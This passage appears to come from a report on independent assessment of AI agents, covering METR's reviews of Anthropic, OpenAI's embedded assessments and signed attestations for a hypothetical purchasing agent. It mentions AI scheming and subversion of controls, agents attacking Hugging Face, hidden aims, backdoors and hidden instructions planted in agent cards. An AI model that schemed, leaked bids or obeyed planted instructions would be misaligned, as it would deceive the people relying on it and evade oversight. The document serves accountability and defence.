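METR also questioned a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence of the model's limits. According to the risk report, none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after someone followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

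In May 2026, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger of AI systems automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

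An assessor of the purchasing agent should likewise distinguish between believing a claim and finding that the developer has shown it to be true. A seller ought to know which finding the assessor is signing.

### Conclusions that rest on private evidence

METR tries to indicate every place where nonpublic information shaped its view. In the March review, it introduced the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence" for objections it had dropped after hearing privately from Anthropic. For example, METR first objected that nobody had explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it an explanation that satisfied it, but the review doesn't include that explanation.

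In another case, METR could disclose more. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human review suggested that those environments were no worse than the rest. METR lowered its objection from significant to minor and published these facts, so readers can judge whether the change was reasonable. The label works best with this much detail. If an assessor often uses it without any, readers have only the assessor's reputation to go on.

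Anthropic had a right to review both texts before publication. It changed nothing in 2025, but in 2026 METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said that no major conclusion depended on the missing detail. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, which METR wants to rule out in future. However, METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report, so people would at least have noticed if no review had appeared.

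METR also published two versions of the March review. One covers the risk report Anthropic sent on 11 February, and the other covers the 3 March revision, which resolved two significant objections and several minor ones. METR recommends the February version to readers. If METR had published only the later review, Anthropic's first draft would look better than it was.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

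Several AI companies promised in September 2026 to let outside assessors work in their offices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

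| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | OpenAI says the scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
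| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site, which the two organisations intend to follow with about eight weeks in early 2027. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. The outside researchers who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face last July had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

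Apollo will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three are claims of absence, so the value of a clean search depends mostly on the fourth.

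In a separate post, Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model will not be enough to detect scheming, and that assessors should also examine intermediate versions, reward signals and how the developer reacted to warning signs. Under the pilot, Apollo gets relevant code, training data and the models' reasoning, and can question intermediate versions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would compromise intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

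#### Redactions and conversations with staff

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusion and the reader's ability to assess it.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, although it comes from the company under assessment. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings.

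Suppose an engineer tells the purchasing agent's assessor that staff load a list of favoured sellers into the agent every morning. Under a rule like Apollo's, the assessor could publish this only if it found the list or the developer confirmed that the list exists. Otherwise, sellers would learn only that the developer had refused to confirm something.

The rule has some justification, since an employee can be wrong or repeat a rumour, and a good assessor would look for a second source anyway. The restriction on who may talk is harder to defend. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the US network NPR, explains that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with a serious concern would probably stay quiet.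 Anthropic's open call for volunteers in 2025 gave METR more freedom, though METR had made little use of it before publishing.

#### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also reported that three former OpenAI safety researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

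OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The access goes well beyond what a customer gets, but it isn't what Altman promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If that happens, Apollo should be ready to issue the equivalent of a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion.

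Much of this criticism was possible only because Apollo had published its terms. Apollo considers the right to publish them essential and calls it "meta-transparency". This is a definite improvement on the contract excerpts OpenAI published a year earlier, which treated the terms themselves as confidential.

### Comparison with the minimum conditions

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares several of these conditions with Apollo's terms and METR's March 2026 review.

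| The Forum's condition | Apollo at OpenAI | METR's review for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator keeps full editorial control | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes | Anthropic held a veto and did not use it |
| Redactions are time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | METR assessed each redaction in public |
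| Access matches that of senior staff who do similar work | Agreed material only, and no Slack | An unredacted report, an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| The evaluator can talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one | With employees whom OpenAI has approved | In 2025, private interviews with volunteers and other staff |

Neither arrangement fully meets the Forum's conditions, and Apollo's contract also falls short of Apollo's own standard. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo says a truly independent evaluation needs the same access an employee has, including all useful data, logs and documents, even those the developer would prefer to hide. Apollo accepted less access as a first step.

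The purchasing agent's developer could meet the access condition much more easily than OpenAI could. The agent's specification has 64 clauses written by a few people, and an assessor could read every internal message about them in a few days. OpenAI has to protect unreleased models and a lot of other research, so a small developer would have much less excuse for offering only OpenAI's terms.

### Who pays the assessor

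The company under assessment usually offers to pay. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Even so, an assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The Forum therefore asks that funding continue even after an unflattering report and that assessors be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. It also says an assessor should have no other significant business with the company.

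Ownership can create the same problem. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A reader would want to know about even an unsuccessful offer. Apollo Research bars individuals with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in its evaluation.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Shopping around works well when searches are unreliable. Suppose the purchasing agent has a hidden preference and each assessor has a 60% chance of finding it. One assessor would miss it 40% of the time. If the developer hires three and publishes only the best result, the chance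 of getting at least one clean report is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, assuming the searches are independent.

The remedy takes little effort. Before each engagement begins, the developer records it in its public log with the assessor's name and the claims to be assessed, and sellers ask what happened to any engagement that produced no report. The developer can also pay a fixed fee in advance and let a trade association of sellers choose the assessor.

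*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay protects users when the problem is a security flaw, but when it is a clause that favours a seller, the delay mainly protects the developer, who could delete the clause and receive a clean statement. The assessor should report the original clause as well as the correction, much as METR published both of its March reviews.

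### Who checks the assessor

Nobody yet licenses AI assessors the way governments license auditors of company accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This AI overseer could withdraw an assessor's accreditation.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, calls on AI companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outsiders assess whether those controls work. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI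 assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, though the omission is real. The column also mentions a new offering for AI agents that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests, repeated every quarter.

An audit required by law is not always useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools. That law seems to have been too narrow in scope to change what employers do. The many current proposals for third-party assessment include recent state laws, federal bills and executive action, according to the Center. Some would require audits of particular uses, and others would create licensed private verifiers or a public body that approves systems before release.

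The Accord would not help a seller who deals with the purchasing agent. It concerns safeguards against the risks of very capable AI, and a promise to favour no seller is an ordinary commercial claim about one product. A law on audits would cover that claim only if it required assessors to compare a company's public statements about an agent with the agent's instructions and behaviour. Until such a law exists, sellers have to get the terms they want from the developer.

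### A signed summary for the purchasing agent

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, argues that every kind of evaluator should follow the same reporting principles, so that readers can interpret and compare results. A page for sellers could follow the outline below, in which all the details are invented.

| Entry | What the assessor signs |
|---|---|
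| Claims | (1) No clause names a seller or relies on a feature that only one known seller has. (2) No clause permits disclosure of a bid. (3) In 3,000 negotiations, no planted price reaches another seller. (4) At most two negotiations in 1,000 contain a false statement. (5) The agent pursues no undeclared aim. |
| Opinion | Claims 1 to 3 are correct. Claim 4 is not. For claim 5, our search found nothing to suggest an undeclared aim (limited assurance only). |
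| Version | Purchasing agent 4.2, with the model version and filter hash listed in the developer's log |
| Commitment | Log entry 31, dated 1 February 2027. We recomputed its value from the full text and the random numbers. |
| Evidence of use | Valid hardware reports with this commitment accompanied every message to sellers from 1 to 26 February. |
| Access | Two of us read all 64 clauses. We ran the agent, read 400 past negotiations chosen at random, and interviewed three employees whom we selected. We did not have the model's weights or training data. |
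| Tests | No leaks in 3,000 negotiations, so the leak rate under test conditions is probably below 0.1%. False statements in 3 of 1,000 negotiations. Ten days of searching for undeclared aims, with a method that found 12 of 20 planted ones. |
| Exceptions | The developer declined an interview with the author of the fraud rules. We did not examine other agents that it may run. |
| Redactions | Two, at the developer's request: the price ceiling and the thresholds in clauses 31 to 38. We have read both, and neither changes our opinion. The developer had no power to alter our conclusions. |
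| Payment | A fixed fee from the developer, paid before work began. We have no other business with the developer or any known seller. |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the commitment, model or filter changes |
| Signature | Name of the assessor, date, and a digital signature over this whole page |

The failure on claim 4 stays in the attestation because the contract fixed the claims before testing. Three false statements in 1,000 negotiations may not worry sellers much, and a developer that publishes the figure gives them some reason to believe the rest of the attestation.

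With the expiry entry, weekly commitments would no longer hide when the developer changes its instructions. Each new commitment would end the attestation unless the assessor confirmed that the text was the same, so if a week passed without that confirmation, sellers would know that something had changed.

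## Deciding whether to rely on an attestation

A seller who receives the assessor's signed page must check whether it applies to the agent now requesting a bid. Software can do most of this by comparing values, but a person should read the claims and exceptions at least once because software can't determine which of them matter to the seller.

### Six checks

| Check | What a failure looks like | What to do |
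|---|---|---|
| Whose signature is it, and is the key valid? | The signature doesn't verify, the key isn't the assessor's, or the assessor has revoked it | Treat the page as unsigned and ask the assessor directly for a valid copy |
| Which claim does it cover? | The seller cares about confidentiality, but the page covers only whether clauses name sellers | Treat confidentiality as the developer's word and ask for that claim |
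| Which model, prompt and tools? | A hash or version name differs from the running agent's | Work out which claims depend on the part that changed |
| Does the commitment match the running agent? | The hardware report contains another commitment, or there is no report | Send nothing confidential until a fresh report matches |
| What did the assessor except? | The exception covers the seller's own case, such as a second agent that nobody examined | Ask about that case and discount the page until there is an answer |
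| Has it expired, or has the assessor withdrawn it? | The date has passed, a condition for early expiry has occurred, or the page is on the assessor's list of withdrawals | If it has expired, ask for a renewal. If the assessor withdrew it, stop relying on it and find out why |

The signature comes first because anyone could have written a page whose signature fails, so the other checks would be pointless.

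A signed file often includes the public key for checking it, and a forger can replace both the key and the signature. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, points out that an embedded key proves the file is intact but not who issued it. The seller should therefore get the assessor's key by another route, such as a contract. A key from any source is worthless if its private half is public, because anyone can sign with it. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a commercial checking tool, includes a test for agents that sign with one such key, an example from a published internet standard.

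Keys also change over time. Sharif (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that AI companies sign every answer and replace the signing key at least monthly. The old key stays on a public list for another 30 days and then moves to the company's archive. This works for an answer that the customer checks within five minutes, but not for an attestation that runs for four months. After the 30 days, neither retired nor revoked keys are on the list, so the seller has to look up a separate revocation notice to tell them apart. An assessor should keep its key on the list for as long as any attestation signed with it is valid.

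A thief who steals the assessor's signing key in October can sign a false attestation and date it 1 September. If the assessor enters each attestation in an append-only log, sellers can keep relying on those logged before the theft and reject the rest.

An assessor may also withdraw a validly signed page, for example after learning that the developer concealed a second agent. The signature will still verify, so the seller has to check the assessor's current list of withdrawals. If the seller can't reach the list, last week's copy is probably good enough for a small order, but the seller should wait before accepting a large one, since someone may be blocking access on purpose.

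### A model update in November

Suppose the assessor issues a new attestation on 1 September 2027 that expires on 31 December. It has the same five claims as before, and this time the evidence supports all of them. In November a seller requests a hardware report and finds that the commitment matches the page but the hash of the model's weights doesn't. The developer confirms that it has moved to a newer version of the model.

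The attestation ended, by its own terms, when the model changed. But the assessor's findings about the text are still good evidence, because the commitment fixes the 64 clauses, the list of tools and the filter's rules, and these are the same as in September.

| Claim | After the update | What the seller needs now |
|---|---|---|
| No clause names a seller or relies on a feature that only one known seller has | Survives, for the sellers known in September | A hardware report with the same commitment |
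| No clause permits disclosure of a bid | Survives | The same report |
| No planted price reaches another seller in 3,000 negotiations | True only of the old model | New trials |
| At most two negotiations in 1,000 contain a false statement | True only of the old model | New trials |
| The agent pursues no undeclared aim | The reading of the clauses survives, but the search of the agent's behaviour does not | A new search, with planted aims in copies of the new model |

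The last row requires new planted aims because the assessor measured the search's success rate on copies of the old model, and a preference that was easy to find in that model may be harder to find in the new one.

The same text can also lead to different behaviour in a different model. Told to press for the lowest price, a more persuasive model might hint at a rival's bid, which the old model might not have done. Clause 23 still forbids disclosure, but nobody has tested how well the new model obeys it.

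The tools also need checking, because the commitment covers the list of tools but not their code. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes agent certificates that include a hash of each tool's source code. For a closed-source tool, the hash can cover only its name, version and public description. If the agent gets freight costs from another company's calculator, that company can change the calculation without changing the hash.

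#### How the stakes decide

How much the missing tests matter depends on what the seller could lose. If *p* is the chance that the agent leaks the bid, *L* is the cost of a leak and *G* is the average profit from bidding, it makes sense to bid when

*p* × *L* < *G*.

On a routine order, *G* might be $2,000 and *L* $10,000, so the seller can accept any chance of a leak below 20%. The rule against disclosure is unchanged and the previous model had a clean record, so the real chance is very probably lower. The seller can therefore bid without waiting.

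A large tender might be worth $20,000 on average but risk leaking a price list, which would cost the seller $4 million if a rival saw it. The highest acceptable chance of a leak is then 0.5%, and there is no evidence yet that the new model's leak rate is that low. By the earlier bound for trials without a failure, 300 negotiations without a leak would still allow a leak rate of 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.5% would take about 600, so the seller should wait for those tests.

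If the tender closes before then, the developer could run it on the September version of the model, provided it's still available. A hardware report would confirm that the developer had used that version. The seller could also leave the price list out of the first bid, or ask for a contract that pays compensation for a leak, which reduces *L*.

### When agents check one another

A seller may also use an agent, and the two agents could run most of these checks without a person. The best-developed basis for this is Agent2Agent, an open standard for communication between different organisations' agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare, without revealing their plans or how their tools work.

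Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its abilities, the address for requests and the login method. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on these cards. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so requests go to the attacker. In the other, the card's descriptions contain hidden instructions for the language model that reads them.

A2A 1.0 specifies exactly how to sign a card and check the signature, but signing is optional. *Card signing*, in the documentation for the agent framework AG2, notes that the signature travels with the card, so it remains valid after the card is stored or passed through a registry. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says that clients should verify any signature on a card, but that they need their own policy on which signers to accept and what to do when a key is revoked.

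A signed card is still a self-declaration, and A2A has no standard registry. Ghumare explains that an agent finds a card either at a fixed address on a website or through a catalogue, which each company has to choose or build for itself. For the purchasing agent, a trade association of sellers could keep a list of trusted assessors and their keys.

The developer could link to the assessor's attestation in an extension of the agent card. Zhou and Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* both attach records of their own in this way. The seller's agent would then proceed as follows:

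1. Ordinary code verifies the card's signature and passes only the fields it needs to the language model, which reduces the risk from hidden instructions.
2. The code fetches the attestation and checks it against an assessor's key that the seller has approved.
3. It requests a fresh hardware report from the purchasing agent and compares it with the attestation.
4. It consults the developer's log and the assessor's list of withdrawals.
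5. If everything matches and the order is below a limit set by the seller, the agent bids. Otherwise, it refers the decision to a person.

#### Receipts for single decisions

The checks described so far take place before a bid. Chueayen proposes a receipt for each decision about whether a request may reach the model. It contains a hash of the request, the model's name, the policies applied, the outcome and a timestamp. The company that runs the system would normally sign this "attestation receipt", so it is closer to a signed log entry than to an assessor's attestation.

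Chueayen lists what a valid receipt does not establish: when the issuer signed it, whether the named model ran, whether the decision was correct, and whether the issuer left out other decisions. Sellers could help detect omitted decisions, because each has its own record of the requests it sent. If a seller sent 40 requests and there are receipts for 38, two receipts are missing.

A rival who obtains the receipt could guess the price in a standard bid form and check each guess against the hash. A commitment that lacks a random number has the same weakness. Chueayen suggests using a secret key in the hash, but then outsiders can no longer check the hash on their own.

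#### The status of each proposal

Chueayen's and Sharif's documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and submission doesn't mean that the IETF endorses it. Another Internet-Draft, *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), would let an agent disclose only selected fields of its card, to reveal less about its capabilities.

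| Proposal | What it helps a relying party check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent cards in A2A 1.0 | That nobody has altered the card since it was signed | Published open standard, with optional signing |
| A registry of agents | Where to find an agent's card | No standard registry in A2A |
| *Agent-SD-JWT* | Selected fields of a card | Individual draft, due to lapse on 1 September 2026 unless renewed |
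| Sharif's signed records | Which model and deployment produced an answer | Individual draft, due to lapse on 2 October 2026 unless renewed |
| Chueayen's receipts | What an issuer recorded about one decision | Individual draft, due to lapse on 9 February 2027 unless renewed |
| Zhou's certificates | An agent's model, tools and permissions | Research prototype |
| Mnemom's Alignment Card | Declared values, and whether logged decisions fit them | Vendor product with open-source code |

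### Mnemom's Alignment Card and verdict proofs

Mnemom, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, has a format for declared goals called the Alignment Card. It records whom the agent works for, its values, what it may do alone, when it must ask a person, and what it must never do. The example card is for a shopping agent that must ask before spending more than 100 and may never share credentials.

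Before two agents work together, Mnemom's software can compare their cards for conflicting values. This check compares only what the agents declare, so a purchasing agent that leaks bids could list confidentiality among its values and pass. Mnemom acknowledges this limit and also warns that an agent can produce perfect decision logs while acting against the interests of the person it serves.

A separate service checks the agent's reasoning against its card while the agent runs. Garden describes two stages in *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*, Mnemom's own account of the system. A language model reads the reasoning and lists any concerns, with a category and severity for each. A short program then applies fixed rules to the list and returns one of three verdicts: clear, needs review, or boundary violation.

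Mnemom produces a zero-knowledge proof that the short program ran correctly, for about half a cent. Garden puts the cost of proving the language model's work at $1,000 or more. FlashProve suggests this figure is out of date, at least for a modified public model.

The proof shows that the service computed the verdict honestly, but the verdict can still be wrong. If the language model overlooks a request for one cent less than a rival's bid, its list of concerns is empty, and the rules correctly turn an empty list into "clear". The proof is valid even though the agent has revealed the bid. Garden accepts this limit and compares the system to an auditor who can prove that they followed their method but not that the method catches everything. The draft standard ERC-8354 has a similar limit, because a faulty program also produces valid proofs.

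Only a test with planted violations can show how often a "clear" verdict is right. If the language model misses 30% of the planted violations, proving the second stage does not reduce that rate.

Mnemom also proves every boundary violation but only a random 10% of other verdicts, and sellers would rely mainly on "clear" verdicts. If the service falsely reported one violation as "clear", there would be a 90% chance that no proof was required. Even if it did so 20 times, there would be about a 12% chance that none of the false verdicts was sampled, assuming the service couldn't influence the selection. A seller with a large tender should ask for a proof of the specific verdict it relies on.

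### Chains of agents

The purchasing agent may depend on other agents. Suppose a manager asks a planning agent for parts, the planning agent sends the order to a freight agent, and the freight agent adds delivery costs and passes the order to the purchasing agent. A seller could have an excellent attestation of the purchasing agent and still lose because the freight agent added a bad delivery cost.

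Zhou examines what anyone can verify in such a chain. Each agent has a certificate listing its model, tools and permissions. Before granting access, a verifier checks the chain of signatures back to a trusted organisation, compares the agent's current tools with those on the certificate, checks its permissions, and looks for a revocation. If an agent certified to write and test code acquires a web browser, the hash of its tools changes and it loses access.

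#### The two theorems

A certificate names a model but can't prove that this model wrote a particular answer. Zhou's main method for checking this is replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the two answers. For agents that aren't guaranteed to give identical output, the verifier calculates the share of characters that match, position by position, and accepts the answer if the share is above a threshold.

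The Bounded Divergence Theorem bounds how much an agent could still deviate after passing *n* such checks, using the earlier calculation for trials without a failure. After 500 passes, a verifier can be 99% confident that the agent would fail the comparison on at most 0.9% of similar prompts. After 50 passes, the figure is about 9%.

The theorem counts only differences large enough to fail the comparison. If the agent changes one digit of a price in a 300-character message, 99.7% of the characters still match, which is above even the strictest threshold Zhou suggests. The bound therefore works best against someone replacing the whole model. The seller in the November case couldn't use it to apply the old test results to the new model, because an updated model would usually word its answers differently and fail the comparison.

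The Chain Verifiability Theorem says that if nobody can verify one agent's work, nobody can trace the output of any later agent back to a legitimate start. In the example, suppose the freight agent runs on a model whose answers vary too much to replay. The proof goes step by step:

1. The freight agent could secretly use another model and add 5% to every seller's delivery cost except one. Its certificate and signature would still be valid.
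2. A replay of the purchasing agent would show that it processed those costs faithfully. It would not show that the costs came from the declared freight model.
3. The purchasing agent's choice then becomes the input for a payment agent, which has the same problem, and so on down the chain.

A missing record of a message between two agents has the same effect, because the verifier then has no reliable input to replay.

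The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives a seller a reason to ask which agents supply the purchasing agent's information and whether anyone has verified them. It doesn't mean that the later outputs are wrong. Zhou suggests putting a person, secure hardware or a second run after the unverifiable agent. The purchasing agent could also compare the freight costs with the carriers' own price lists, which would check the figures without verifying the agent that supplied them.

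#### What the tests found

Replay depends on a model giving similar answers each time it is run, and some models' answers vary widely. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers with random sampling switched off. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own earlier answers in 98.7% of characters on average, but Kimi K2.5 matched in only 16.9%. Answers from different providers' models matched in 11.4%, so Kimi's repeats were hard to tell from another model's answers. At the best threshold for all nine models, the share of genuine repeats rejected and the share of substitutes accepted added up to 43%. Zhou recommends using the more repeatable models in the middle of a chain.

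Zhou tested the checks on a research assistant made of five agents, with real calls to Claude models. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. They caught all seven attacks that Zhou tried, while none of the three more conventional set-ups caught any.

This shows that the software works and is fast enough, but it is weaker evidence that the software would stop a determined attacker. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defences, and each attack broke a rule that the system explicitly checks. Only one of the seven attacks tested replay, and there the attacker replaced the agent's answer so completely that no characters matched. In a separate experiment, replay detected small models with planted backdoors at least 90% of the time. Zhou acknowledges that subtler changes might escape detection.

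#### Assumptions that matter to a seller

Zhou assumes that agents may be compromised but that the people and organisations above them are honest. This is reasonable for a company that wants to control its own agents, but a seller worries about the developer, which is one of those organisations. If the developer certifies an agent that favours one seller, every check passes. The certificate also omits the system prompt, so the developer would have to add the commitment to the 64 clauses.

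The operator of the shared log also has to be honest, at least about keeping every record in its original order. The verifier needs the same version of the model and the original inputs, which for the purchasing agent include the secret clauses. An assessor could run the replay under a confidentiality agreement, or a program could run it in an enclave. Zhou also offers a zero-knowledge version that hides the text, but it proves only that two answers match, so the verifier still has to trust whoever ran the model the second time.

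### How attestations mislead

Readers can easily take a badge to mean more than it does. When a logged decision fits an agent's card, Mnemom's software prints "Verified", which a hurried buyer may take to mean safe. Mnemom still warns against this reading in the documentation for a later release, but a badge can appear without that warning. If the purchasing agent's website displays "Independently assessed", sellers may assume that the assessor tested confidentiality when the contract covered only checking whether any clause names a seller. A better badge would state the claim and date, such as "No clause names a seller, 1 September 2027", and link to the full page.

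An old attestation can look exactly like a current one. The signature on a stored agent card protects against tampering, but last year's card still verifies. A registry that copies cards and attestations should show when it last checked for newer versions, and a seller's software should fetch them from their original source before any important bid.

The hardest problem to notice is a signed record that mixes the developer's own statements with independent findings. An example record in Sharif's draft contains a hash of the training data, a statement that all the data is licensed, and the result of a screening that flagged none of 15 million documents as poisoned. An outsider with the data could check the hash, but the other two items are claims by the company that trained the model. The company's signature covers all three equally.

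Chueayen's receipts contain a similar field for money saved, kept so that older software still works. The draft forbids verifiers from treating it as proof of savings, but a person who sees the figure beside a green tick may do so anyway.

An assessor can avoid this by labelling the source of every statement. On the purchasing agent's page, "the developer runs no other agents" should appear as the developer's statement, and "no clause names a seller" as the assessor's finding. Software that displays the page should keep those labels, and a seller's agent should rely only on the assessor's findings when deciding whether to bid.
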